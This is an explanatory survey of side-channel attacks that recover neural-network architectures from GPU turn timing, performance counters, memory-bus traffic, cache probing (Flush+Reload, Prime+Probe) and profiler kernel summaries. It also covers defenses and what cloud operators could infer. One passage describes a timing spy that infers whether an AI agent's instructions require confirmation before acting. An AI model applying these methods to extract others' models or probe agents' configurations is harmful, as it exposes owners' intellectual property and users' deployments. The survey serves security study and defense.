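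F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The spy's average F1 score was 86.6%. An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a classifier with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 score of 18%, although the simple average is 55%.

This is a good score on a narrow task. The classifier recovered one dimension of one small network, and the attacker already knew everything else about the program. The classifier also chose only among sizes it had seen in training. Naghibijouybari and colleagues give the range of sizes but not how many there were. If they used every power of two, there were eleven, and random guessing would have been right 9% of the time. They call the attack a proof of concept and expect the same principles to extend to other models.

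The journal version adds an observation about GPUs without MPS, where programs take turns. Naghibijouybari and colleagues launched many very short spy kernels so that they would run between the victim's kernels. The spy's counters still varied with the victim's network, because each context switch slowed the next kernel, especially its use of caches and memory.

### The cost of a context switch

*Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used that slowdown to attack whole networks. The spy and the victim ran in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, and took turns on its GPU. The victim filled the caches with its own weights and activations, so on its next turn the spy had to fetch its data from main memory again, and its counters recorded the extra traffic. The amount of extra traffic depended on which layer the victim had just run.

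A spy that gets one set of readings per turn can measure the victim's activity only coarsely. The RoBERTa summary by Anwar and colleagues implies about 57 milliseconds of GPU time and 325 kernel launches per inference. If each turn lasted 2 milliseconds, the victim would launch about eleven kernels per turn, and the spy would have to interpret their combined effect.

Wei and colleagues therefore slowed the victim down. As Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attack, the spy ran several lightweight kernels at once, which stretched each of the victim's layers over a longer time and so gave the spy more readings per layer. The spy collected the readings with CUPTI, NVIDIA's library for profiling tools. The attacker then worked out the architecture in three steps:

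1. A classifier labeled the readings with layer types, such as convolution, pooling (which shrinks an image by summarizing small patches) or fully connected. It was an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences that uses earlier readings to interpret later ones.
2. Other LSTMs estimated the hyperparameters of the layers, meaning the settings that a designer chooses: the number of neurons, the number and size of the filters, and the stride, which is how far a filter moves at each step.
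3. Common design rules corrected some of the mistakes. Pooling normally comes after convolution, for instance, so a pooling layer at the very start of a network is probably an error.

These classifiers need correctly labelled examples. An attacker can produce them by training their own networks and recording when each operation runs. Wei and colleagues recorded these times with TensorFlow's timeline profiler.

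According to Kim and colleagues, the attack targeted two image-recognition networks, ZFNet and VGG16, and a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers). Mohammadi and colleagues report that it reconstructed ZFNet and VGG16 with high precision. That is far more than the single dimension recovered in 2018. But all three networks are simple chains in which every layer feeds only the next. Many later networks have branches and shortcuts, which a list of layers in execution order does not fully describe.

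The attack depended on the victim training a network. A training program runs the same layers in the same order thousands of times, so the spy gets many noisy recordings of one network and can use some to correct others. Each round also includes a backward pass, which gives the spy more readings. A single inference is over in milliseconds and may give the spy only a few dozen readings. A busy inference service also runs the same network repeatedly, but its batch sizes and input lengths can change from one request to the next.

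### Timing the victim's turns

Kim and colleagues' attack uses timing instead of performance counters. The spy runs an empty loop in a single GPU thread and asks CUDA to record the time before and after it. The loop uses almost no memory or cache, so the victim can hardly disturb it except by taking a turn on the GPU before the loop finishes. The clock keeps running during that turn, so the spy can calculate how long it lasted.

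To do this, Kim and colleagues first had to find the maximum length of a turn, which NVIDIA does not publish. On an RTX 3080, they ran loops of 0.5 to 10 milliseconds, first alone and then beside a program that repeated a 1.8-millisecond matrix multiplication. Short loops took the same time in both cases. From 2.5 milliseconds on, the loop took about 2 milliseconds longer beside the other program, and further delays appeared at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 milliseconds. When they varied the loop length in finer steps, the first delay appeared at 2.1 milliseconds. The delays occur because a loop longer than one turn has to wait for the other program before it can finish, and a loop longer than two turns has to wait twice.

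The spy uses a loop of 2.5 milliseconds. It runs for 2.1 milliseconds, waits while the victim has one turn, and needs another 0.4 to finish. The switching and measurement add about 0.2, so that

victim's turn = measured time − 2.5 − 0.2 milliseconds.

If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. The victim's turns vary in length because a program with little work waiting gives up the GPU before the limit. A 3-millisecond kernel would appear as two turns, the first about 2.1 milliseconds long and the second about 0.9. The spy launches the loop repeatedly to get a long list of the victim's turn lengths in their original order.

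Different networks produce different patterns in this list. With most ResNet models, the majority of measurements fell between 4.5 and 5.0 milliseconds, which means the victim was using nearly its full turn. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern was longer. Adding batch normalization, a step that rescales the output of each layer, produced extra measurements of 3.0 to 4.0 milliseconds, which correspond to turns of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 milliseconds.

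Kim and colleagues tested 20 image-recognition networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. To train an LSTM classifier, they recorded each network over 100 training epochs, each a single pass through 4,000 images. They tested the classifier on 50 new epochs of each network with the same images and 50 with different ones. They used three NVIDIA GPUs, an RTX 2080 Ti (Turing), an RTX 3080 (Ampere) and an RTX 4090 (Ada Lovelace). The average F1 score was 94.8% with the same images and 94.0% with different ones. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The small gap between the two tests indicates that the recorded pattern comes from the network and hardly depends on the images it trains on.

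Other programs on the GPU made the attack much less reliable. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three copies of another Rodinia benchmark in the background, both while recording the known networks and during the attack. The F1 scores were:

| Copies while recording known networks | One copy during attack | Two copies during attack | Three copies during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
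| One | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
| Two | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| Three | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The average was 85.9% when the background load was the same in both phases and 67.7% when it differed. An attacker could do better by recording the known networks at several loads and checking the current load with nvidia-smi, which ordinary users can run. But real users start and stop jobs at unpredictable times, so the load may change during a recording.

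Kim and colleagues' classifier only picks from its list of 20 networks, although they call the result model recovery. Unlike Wei and colleagues' LSTMs, it does not estimate widths or filter sizes. Batch size is another likely source of error, because larger batches make most kernels run longer, which changes the pattern. An attacker might have to record every candidate at several batch sizes. The attack improves on earlier ones because the spy needs no special permission or old software. It ran as an ordinary program on machines with all security patches installed.

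Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySniff*, adapted the spy to target AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a file system on a user's behalf. They used it to infer whether an agent's operating instructions required it to ask before taking a consequential action or allowed it to go ahead. The victim was a mixture-of-experts model on an A100. The instruction influenced which experts processed the text that followed, and this changed the timing because the serving software ran each chosen expert as separate work. In the main test, the spy identified the instruction with 94.2% accuracy, averaged over the two settings, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker knew the model, both possible instructions and the exact task, and had recorded that task under each instruction beforehand. Some serving software instead combines the experts into a fixed sequence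 of kernels, which would probably weaken the signal.

### What still works

The counter-based attacks of 2018 and 2020 are now mostly of historical interest. Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which restricted performance counters to administrators. Wei and colleagues got around the restriction by installing an older driver in their virtual machine, but drivers from before the restriction predate the A100 and do not support it or any later data-center GPU.

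The timing attack still works when the spy shares a GPU with the victim and the two take turns of varying length. Operators can remove either condition. Under MPS, Kim and colleagues' spy saw no turns when the other program was also written in CUDA, as nearly all neural-network software for NVIDIA GPUs is. But MPS also brings back the simultaneous competition for caches that the 2018 attack exploited, and a spy might be able to measure it by timing its own memory accesses. Kim and colleagues also suggest giving every program turns of equal length, so that the spy would measure the same delay whatever the victim was running. A plugin for the cluster-management software Kubernetes can do this.

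Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a stronger defense, which divides a data-center GPU into partitions with their own processors and memory. A spy in one partition cannot observe the turns in another, but Fu and colleagues could still read the whole board's power draw from a separate partition. In *PolicySniff*, the spy and the agent shared either an undivided A100 or a single partition.

Researchers have also found leaks across boundaries of this kind. Several involve the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache that records where a program's data sits in physical memory. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a covert channel between separate GPU instances through a shared TLB. Two programs must cooperate to pass messages through a covert channel, so it doesn't by itself expose an unwilling victim. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs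 for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) use TLBs to attack users in other virtual machines.

A customer with their own GPU may still share the machine with neighbours. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, studied NVIDIA's DGX machines, in which fast links connect several GPUs. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, their spy program recovered the number of neurons in a network running on a different GPU. Customers who rent the entire machine avoid this risk.

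### The operator's position

A cloud operator has several advantages over a spy. Because it runs the machines, it can take at least some readings directly from the hardware instead of inferring the customer's activity from delays in another program. It therefore faces less noise and doesn't need to slow the customer down. It also knows which type of GPU the customer is using and how many other customers share it, so it can match the background load. In Kim and colleagues' tests, doing so improved results by 18 percentage points.

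But operators often rent out whole GPUs, particularly for large models. A customer alone on a GPU doesn't take turns with anyone or lose cached data to another user's program, so the signals these three attacks rely on are absent. The attacks' high success rates are therefore little evidence of what an operator could learn from such a rental.

An operator could in principle act as the neighbour by running its own spy program on the customer's GPU, if the rental arrangement still let it start programs there. The customer would probably notice, because in Fu and colleagues' experiment the spy program raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds.

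## Recovering layers from memory traffic and cache accesses

Two studies reconstructed networks that the attacker had never seen, using traces of inference instead of training. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang et al., 2020) recovered the order of layers in a network running on a GPU from each kernel's run time and the amount of data it read and wrote. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) recovered the dimensions of the matrices that a network multiplied on a CPU.

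### From kernels to a list of layers

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can open the device, such as a car's driving computer. Every copy of the product runs the same network, so an attacker who extracts it from one copy can use it against all the others. The attacker taps the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the host, and the bus between the GPU and its memory. Messages on the PCIe bus mark the start and end of each kernel, so the attacker can calculate its run time. The memory bus carries the address of every read and write. The attacker doesn't need the data, so encrypting it would not stop the attack. An attacker who could only pick up electromagnetic emissions would get the volume of data but not the addresses, and could reconstruct only networks in which every layer feeds the next.

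In their experiments, Hu and colleagues took run times and data volumes from the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40, an older data-center GPU, running PyTorch and cuDNN, instead of tapping a bus. A bus probe might give noisier measurements. The results apply more directly to someone who can read performance counters, as a cloud operator may be able to.

Kernels and layers do not match one to one. Hu and colleagues note in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), an earlier version of the study, that a single convolution can become more than ten kernels. The cuDNN library chooses among seven convolution algorithms at run time. A typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 kernels, and many kernels from different layers look alike. A classifier that considered each kernel separately misclassified about 30% of them, and more than half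 in deeper networks.

Speech recognition software has a similar problem. It cuts a recording into short frames, several of which may cover one sound, and a single frame is often ambiguous. The software resolves the ambiguity by considering which sequences of sounds are likely. Hu and colleagues treat kernels as the frames and layers as the sounds:

1. They describe each kernel by its run time, the bytes it reads, the bytes it writes, and the ratio of the previous kernel's output to its own. If addresses are available, they add how many kernels back its oldest input comes from.
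2. An LSTM, the type of sequence network that Wei and colleagues also used, gives each kernel a probability for each of seven layer types. These are convolution, fully connected, batch normalization, ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), pooling, addition and concatenation.
3. A decoder searches for the list of layers with the highest overall probability. It merges neighbouring kernels that belong to one layer, so that three convolution kernels in a row can become a single convolution.

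Suppose a kernel's measurements alone give a 45% probability that it is batch normalization and a 40% probability that it is ReLU. If the previous kernel was clearly an addition, ReLU becomes the better guess, because designers often put ReLU after an addition but rarely put normalization there.

To train the LSTM, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks with varying layers, connections and dimensions, and set aside a fifth of them to check for overfitting. They then tested the LSTM on well-known image networks. They calculated its error rate as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the predicted list of layers, divided by the true number of layers. Two mistakes on a 50-layer network would give an error rate of 4%.

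| Network | Addresses available | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 2.0% |
| VGG19 | No | 1.7% |
| ResNet34 | Yes | 4.0% |
| ResNet101 | Yes | 6.7% |
| ResNet152 | Yes | 6.8% |
| NASNet-Large | Yes | 14.4% |

These error rates are low for a method that does not choose from a list of known networks. AlexNet and VGG19 are simple chains, while NASNet-Large, which came from an automated design search, has many branches. An error rate of 14% would mean about 70 mistakes in a list of 500 layers, so the result for such a network is only a rough approximation.

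Most of the accuracy came from the context supplied by the sequence model. On random networks, the full method had an error rate of 6.5% for simple chains and 10.4% for complex networks, compared with 18% and 50% without the sequence model. Context also helped against noise. When Hu and colleagues raised the maximum distortion of the measurements from 5% to 30%, the average error rate rose only from 8% to 16%. A customer who added dummy reads and writes to hide a network would therefore gain little unless the dummy traffic also suggested false connections between layers.

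### Connections and sizes

A list of layers does not show which layer feeds which, so Hu and colleagues find the connections by looking for data that one layer writes and a later layer reads. During inference, the program reads the weights and the input image but never changes them, so only intermediate results are both written and read. If layer 7 reads an address that layer 3 wrote, the method infers that layer 3 feeds layer 7. Caches keep some reads and writes from reaching memory, but a few shared addresses are enough to reveal a connection. The GPU also runs the branches of a network one after another, so the results of an early branch have usually left the cache by the time a later layer combines the branches. Reads in addition layers missed the cache more than 98% of the time, and those in concatenation layers more than half the time.

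The bytes a ReLU layer reads from main memory show how many numbers the previous layer produced, because more than 98% of its reads go there and ReLU leaves the shape of its input unchanged. For the first block of ResNet18, Hu and colleagues estimated 803,008 numbers. The true figure is 802,816 (112 × 112 pixels × 64 channels, one for each filter). Accuracy reached 98% for most layer types but was lower for fully connected layers, which usually come last, where the data is small enough to stay in the cache.

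A layer output of 802,816 values could have the shape 112 × 112 × 64 or 224 × 224 × 16, so the total alone doesn't determine the shape. Hu and colleagues narrow the options by requiring neighbouring layers to have compatible shapes, and by assuming that images are square and that filters move one pixel at a time. In ResNet18, the first layer's filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the image width from 224 to 112. The one-pixel assumption would keep the width at 224, so the same total would imply 16 filters instead of 64.

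Such an error can greatly distort an estimate of model size. A convolution's parameter count is the filter's area times the number of input channels times the number of output channels. If an observer underestimates both channel counts by a factor of four, the estimated parameter count will be sixteen times too low, even though the estimated volume of data is almost exact.

Hu and colleagues chose at random among the dimensions that fitted, because they didn't need exact ones for their goal, which was to alter images slightly so that the victim's network would misclassify them as a chosen object. Attackers develop such images on substitute networks and hope that they also fool the victim's network. Images developed on four reconstructions of ResNet18 succeeded in 75.9% of cases, compared with 43% for substitutes from the rest of the ResNet family and 14.6 to 25.5% for other substitutes. Estimating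 a model's size would require more accurate dimensions than this attack did.

### Counting the blocks of a matrix multiplication

Yan and colleagues measured dimensions directly. Their attacker runs a program on a different core of the victim's CPU, and the two cores share the last-level cache, the largest on the chip. The attacker also knows which linear algebra library the victim uses. One of the two libraries they studied was OpenBLAS, whose code is public.

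A CPU multiplies large matrices much faster if it works on blocks that fit in its caches. OpenBLAS therefore runs nested loops over blocks. To multiply an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix on Yan and colleagues' machine, it used blocks of up to 512 along m, 256 along k and 16,384 along n. The number of passes through each loop is

passes over m = m ÷ 512, passes over k = k ÷ 256, passes over n = n ÷ 16,384,

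each rounded up. An attacker who counts the passes can therefore place each dimension within a range one block wide.

Two OpenBLAS functions make the passes visible. One copies a block of the first matrix into a buffer, and the other copies a strip of 24 columns from the second matrix. For each block along k, OpenBLAS copies one block of the first matrix, then all the strips of the second matrix one at a time, and then the remaining blocks of the first matrix. It multiplies after copying each strip and each of the remaining blocks.

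The attacker checks every 2,000 processor cycles whether either function has run. In Flush+Reload, the attacker and victim share one copy of the library in memory. The attacker removes a piece of the function's code from the cache, waits, and then times a read of that code. A fast read means the victim has run the function and so brought the code back into the cache. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks whether the victim has pushed some of it out. Prime+Probe is noisier but more practical, because most cloud providers turn off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload needs.

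Take a convolution whose multiplication has m = 3,136, k = 2,304 and n = 256. The attacker would observe a pattern that repeats nine times. Each repetition has seven copies of blocks from the first matrix and eleven copies of strips from the second. The three dimensions follow from these counts and from the time that some of the passes take:

- **n:** Eleven strips of 24 columns mean that n lies between 241 and 264. A full block along n would have 683 strips, so there is only one pass over n.
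- **k:** Nine repetitions mean that k lies between 2,049 and 2,304. The last repetitions take as long as the others, so every block is full and k = 2,304.
- **m:** Seven copies mean that m lies between 3,073 and 3,584. OpenBLAS divides what remains after five full blocks equally between the last two. If each of these takes 0.5625 times as long as a full block, m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136.

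An error of 1% in that last timing would change m by about 6. The timing does not help when a dimension is at most two blocks long, because there is no full block to compare against. For m up to 1,024 and k up to 512, the attacker gets only a range.

### From matrices to layers and batch size

In a fully connected layer, the three dimensions are the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the batch size. For a convolution, the program first rearranges the image and the filters into matrices. In Yan and colleagues' measurements, n is then the number of filters, m is the number of positions in the output image, and k is the number of input channels times the area of a filter.

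In the example, n lies between 241 and 264. Yan and colleagues assume that designers use multiples of 64, which leaves 256 filters. The output has 3,136 positions, or 56 × 56. If the previous layer also had 256 filters, this layer has 256 input channels. Each filter then has an area of 2,304 ÷ 256 = 9, so it is 3 × 3.

In the software that Yan and colleagues studied, each convolutional layer performs one matrix multiplication per image in the batch. A layer's multiplications have the same dimensions and run consecutively, so the attacker can count them to find the batch size. Two adjacent layers of identical shape would look like one layer with twice the batch size, but the attacker could detect this by comparing the count with those for other layers.

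An attacker can also use rules about how layers fit together to fill gaps in the measurements. For one layer of ResNet-50, the attack could only narrow k to between 68 and 384. It estimated that the previous layer had 118 filters (the true number is 128). Since k must equal this number times the square of the filter width, and 118 × 4 = 472 is too large, the filters had to be 1 × 1.

Connections were harder to recover. When a network adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, the pause before the next multiplication is longer than the matrix sizes would explain. The two outputs must also have the same dimensions, which helps the attacker find the earlier layer. Yan and colleagues describe this working for one of ResNet-50's four types of module, but it failed for two others, whose small matrices made the pauses too short. The attack also cannot distinguish pooling from a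 convolution whose filters move several pixels at a time, since both shrink the image.

### How far the search narrowed

Yan and colleagues report their results as the number of architectures that remain possible. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on a four-core Intel workstation, using OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL library. MKL's code is not public, but they worked out its block sizes by gradually enlarging a matrix until the number of passes increased.

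| Method | Library | VGG-16: candidates left | ResNet-50: candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload | MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe | MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of remaining candidates is more informative than the size of the reduction, because the starting number depends on what the attacker already knows. For VGG-16, Yan and colleagues count only five distinct layers, each with 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 possible filter sizes, which gives 352 options per layer and 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², for all five. In the 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy*, VGG started with more than 10³⁵ candidates but also ended with 16.

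An attacker would still have to train the remaining candidates to see which one behaves most like the victim. Assuming two GPU-days per network and $3 per hour, Yan and colleagues estimated the cost at about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and more than $884,000 for 6,144. An observer who only wanted to estimate model size could skip this step if the candidates had similar parameter counts.

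The very large number left for ResNet-50 in the last row comes from a special routine that MKL uses for small matrices. That routine has only one loop, and Prime+Probe was too noisy to follow it. The attack therefore depends on the library as well as the network. It was also tested under favourable conditions, since the victim used a single thread and both programs ran under the same operating system without virtual machines.

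### Fused kernels and compiled networks

Both studies examined software that runs a network layer by layer through general-purpose libraries. Compilers for neural networks can instead merge several layers into one kernel, which is called operator fusion. Without fusion, a convolution followed by batch normalization and ReLU takes at least three kernels, and each writes its result to memory for the next one to read. A fused kernel keeps the intermediate results on the chip and writes only the final result to memory.

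Customers use fusion because it saves time. *TVM* (2018), which introduces an open-source compiler, reports speedups of 1.6 to 3.8 times over other software on an NVIDIA Titan X, partly from fusing operators. *FusionStitching* (2018), which presents a fusion system for TensorFlow, also reports notably fewer kernels.

Fusion removes much of the information that Hu and colleagues used. A ReLU inside a fused kernel has no reads of its own, so the best measure of layer size is lost. The connections between fused layers no longer appear in the memory traffic, and a kernel may belong to several layer types at once. Hu and colleagues suggest compiling a network with TVM as a possible defense. However, a fused kernel must still write its final result to memory, and the volume of that write should reveal the size of the last layer's output.

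Later work indicates that fusion makes the order of layers harder to recover, but not impossible. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, found that earlier methods failed on networks with fused layers. Their method works from GPU traces of networks compiled with TVM. It first learns which operations typically share a fused kernel, then uses the order of the operations to predict the list of layers. It outperformed earlier methods and worked on both image networks and recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text.

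CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, lets a program submit a whole series of kernels in one launch. Someone watching the PCIe bus would then see far fewer messages and might be unable to separate the kernels to time them. A profiler on the machine can still record each kernel individually, along with its name, which can also help identify the model.

On CPUs, a compiler can produce a standalone program that contains its own code for each layer. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains why this defeats Yan and colleagues' attack. The program no longer calls a shared library, so the attacker has no known functions to watch, and block sizes can differ between layers.

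Liu and colleagues found that the compiler creates a new signal when it chooses the loops for each layer according to the layer's dimensions. These loops produce a repeating pattern in the cache. The attack turns the pattern into a short numerical fingerprint and counts how often the pattern repeats. It then looks up the most similar entry in a database of layers that the attacker compiled and recorded in advance.

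The full collection held 372 layers from 30 image networks. Liu and colleagues kept the two networks they attacked, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data. With measurements from the last-level cache, the attack recovered every layer type and dimension of VGG16. For ResNet18, it got 95.2% of layer types and 92.6% of dimensions right when the network was compiled with TVM, and all of them right when it was compiled with Glow. Measurements from the smaller cache next to each core were less reliable, and the attack got 71.9 to 96.2% of dimensions right with them.

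This attack can reconstruct a network it has not seen, but only from layers in its database. Image networks often reuse the same layer shapes, which probably helped. A model with unusual dimensions would match the wrong entry, whereas Yan and colleagues' block counts work for any dimensions that are large enough.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, assumed an attacker with the powers of a cloud operator. The victim's network ran on a CPU inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The operator can still interrupt the program after almost every instruction and measure how long each one took. Park and colleagues used these timings to work out which functions the program had called, and then which paths it had taken within each function. They recovered architectures with 93.6 to 97.3% accuracy for three software libraries.

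The attacker in that study had to know the exact version of the library and have a copy of the program, but not of the network. The method also relies on interrupting a CPU one instruction at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to a network running on a GPU. The study still shows that someone who controls the machine can learn a network's structure without reading protected memory.

### Transformers

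Neither of the 2020 studies tested a transformer, and Mohammadi and colleagues still list threats to transformer-based models as a direction for future research. Hu and colleagues' LSTM would need new training to recognize attention, which is not among its seven layer types, though they expect adding other operations to be straightforward.

An observer learns less from the order of layers in a transformer than in an image network. A transformer repeats one block, so an observer who knows the standard design can predict almost the whole list, and only the number of repetitions is new. By the 12Lh² rule, a model with 32 layers has about 1.6 billion parameters if its hidden size is 2,048, 6.4 billion if it is 4,096 and 25.8 billion if it is 8,192, even though all three versions have the same layers in the same order. Miscounting the layers by one would change the estimate by about 3%, but a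 10% error in the hidden size would change it by about 20%.

Even without fusion, Hu and colleagues' way of measuring size would not determine the hidden size, because the volume of data that passes between layers is the number of tokens times the hidden size. A batch of 2,048 tokens in a model of width 4,096 produces as much data as 4,096 tokens in a model of width 2,048. Block counts like those of Yan and colleagues would distinguish these cases, because they measure each dimension separately. For a model that generates text one token at a time, the token dimension might be too small to measure, but the hidden size would still be large enough.

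On a GPU, the number of thread blocks reflects only two of the three dimensions, those of the output. In both examples above, the query, key and value step needs 768 tiles of 128 × 256. The third dimension is the number of products summed to produce each output number. The kernel computes this sum in an internal loop, which has no separate entry in a trace but does affect run time. The wider model sums 4,096 products for each output number instead of 2,048, so its kernel should take about twice as long on the same GPU.

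An observer who knows both the launch shape and the run time could therefore tell these two models apart in principle, if the kernels run with similar efficiency. The observer could also distinguish them by counting the bytes that each kernel loads, because the wider model's weight matrix for this step is four times as large.

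## Identifying a model from the names and run times of its kernels

A kernel summary lists each kernel's name, call count and run time, but not the order or shape of the launches. Anwar and colleagues showed with InferNet that this summary can be enough to recognize a model from a list of known ones. InferNet extends *EZClone* (Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) from 36 image networks to 90 candidates that include language models. Both attacks used nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler, and assumed that the attacker had permission to run it.

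### Information in kernel names

NVIDIA puts technical details in the names of its kernels. In volta_sgemm_128x64_tn, from the RoBERTa summary, "volta" is the GPU generation for which NVIDIA wrote the kernel, although it also runs on the newer T4. The letters "tn" mean that the first input matrix is transposed in memory (rows and columns swapped) and the second is not. Some cuDNN kernel names contain "winograd", a method that uses fewer multiplications for convolutions with small filters. *AutoKernel* (2026), which presents a tool for speeding up kernels, sorts kernels into nine types of operation by matching patterns in their names.

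An observer who also knows the launch shape can work out the size of the output matrix from the tile size in the kernel's name. In the forum thread *What does "sliced1x4_nn" mean in matmul?*, a user multiplied a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix by a 3,072 × 64 one. cuBLAS ran a kernel with 64 × 32 tiles on a grid of 1 × 96 thread blocks. Multiplying 96 by 32 gives 3,072, the longer dimension of the output. *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* (2024), which presents a tool for predicting run times, also takes the tile sizes of matrix multiplications from kernel names.

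Without the launch shape, the tile size gives only a hint about the matrix's size. *CUDA-L2* (2025) reports the best settings that an automated search found for 1,000 matrix multiplications, and in these the correlation between tile height and matrix height was 0.65. Typical tile height was about 60 rows for matrices with at most 256 rows and about 160 for those with more than 4,000.

### GoogLeNet and RoBERTa

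Anwar and colleagues print parts of two summaries from the T4, one for the image network GoogLeNet and one for RoBERTa. Each covers ten inferences.

| | GoogLeNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 6 million | About 355 million |
| Kernel with the most run time | Winograd convolution: 190 calls, 73 µs on average | Matrix multiplication, 128 × 64 tiles: 720 calls, 236 µs |
| Next kernel | Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 tiles: 190 calls, 33 µs | Matrix multiplication, 128 × 128 tiles: 240 calls, 361 µs |
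| Copies from host to GPU | 354 copies, 3.9 ms in total | 302 copies, 286 ms in total |
| Average processor clock | 563 MHz | 752 MHz |
| Average power | 27.9 W | 34.5 W |
| Average temperature | 51.5 °C | 62.1 °C |

The call counts closely follow the structure of GoogLeNet. PyTorch's version has 57 convolutional layers: 19 with 3 × 3 filters, 37 with 1 × 1 filters and one with 7 × 7 filters. The Winograd kernel ran 19 times per inference, once for each 3 × 3 layer. When Weiss and colleagues profiled the same network on another GPU, the Quadro RTX 8000, with older software, the Winograd kernel again ran 19 times, a second convolution kernel ran 37 times and a batch normalization kernel ran 57 times. An expert who knew the usual designs could work out much of the network from these counts without a classifier.

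RoBERTa's call counts fit either 12 or 24 layers. The parameter count shows that it has 24, because 355 million is the size of RoBERTa's large version, which has 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024. The 12Lh² rule gives 302 million parameters for the layers, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens adds 51 million. The number of copies also fits 24 layers. If each layer has 12 parameter arrays, the token representations have four more, and there are ten inputs, the program would make 24 × 12 + 4 + 10 = 302 copies.

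The hidden size is harder to get from the summary, because one line can combine multiplications of several sizes. The 720 calls took between 81 and about 440 microseconds each. In each layer, the kernel probably handled the query, key and value step (3h² parameters), the output of attention (h²) and the narrowing step (4h²). Anwar and colleagues write that every combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel, but this example suggests that one kernel can handle several combinations.

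Copy time roughly indicates model size because the summary includes the time spent loading the weights. RoBERTa has about 59 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and its copies took 74 times as long. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and copy speed depends on the machine, but the estimate would not require the model to be on a list of known models.

Related networks can also have quite different summaries. InceptionV3, a later design in the same family as GoogLeNet, spent 39% of its time in kernels that compute convolutions with Fourier transforms and 22% in one that multiplies a matrix by a vector.

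### Recognizing 60 models

Anwar and colleagues recorded 20 profiles of each of the 90 candidates on the T4 and 20 on the Quadro RTX 8000, for a total of 3,600. Each profile covers ten inferences, each on a single all-zero input. The PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of a network count as separate candidates, and 24 image networks appear in both, so there are about 66 different designs. Anwar and colleagues compare InferNet with six earlier classifiers, none of which had more than 20 candidates.

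Their central comparison uses the T4 profiles of the 60 PyTorch models, 56 for images and four for text. They trained classifiers on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. Each profile provides 849 numbers. Of these, 447 describe kernels, 375 describe the program's calls to the CUDA software (for example to launch a kernel), and 27 come from readings such as clock speed, power and temperature.

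The most accurate of the seven classifiers was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts profiles with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain kernel ran for more than 5 milliseconds. Naive Bayes calculates how likely each number would be for each candidate and multiplies the results. The nearest-neighbours classifier looks for the most similar profiles in the training data. Their accuracy on the test profiles was:

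| Information used | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 99.7% | 96.0% |
| Kernels | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Calls to CUDA | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| Clock, power, temperature and similar readings | 61.3% | 43.6% | 47.3% |
| Only whether certain kernels and calls occurred | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time, so even the accuracies in the last two rows are far above chance. The classifiers identified about half of the profiles just from which kernels ran, and needed counts and times for the rest.

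The system readings were less reliable. With them, the random forest identified all of its training profiles but only 61.3% of the new ones, so it had partly learned details specific to particular runs. For example, a GPU's temperature depends on what it was doing before the run. The profiles also reduce each reading to a few statistics, such as its average, minimum and maximum, which discards any pattern over time.

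Four of the seven classifiers reached about 100% accuracy with only three measurements: the total and average time of the kernel volta_sgemm_128x64_tn, and the total time of a kernel that adds up partial results when a library splits one long multiplication among several thread blocks. Three measurements can separate 60 models because repeated runs of one model give nearly identical results, so even small differences between models are detectable. Most of the classifiers did as well with one training profile per model as with the full set.

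These three measurements are specific to the list and the software. In *EZClone*, which had no language models and used an older version of PyTorch, the best three measurements came from kernels for number comparison, batch normalization and convolution.

Anwar and colleagues also tested versions of the 56 image networks they had retrained to sort pictures into 10 classes instead of 1,000, which changes the weights and the size of the last layer. With the 25 most useful kernel measurements, the random forest and naive Bayes still identified every network. With all 450, the accuracy of naive Bayes fell to 63.5%, probably because some of the extra measurements reflect the last layer.

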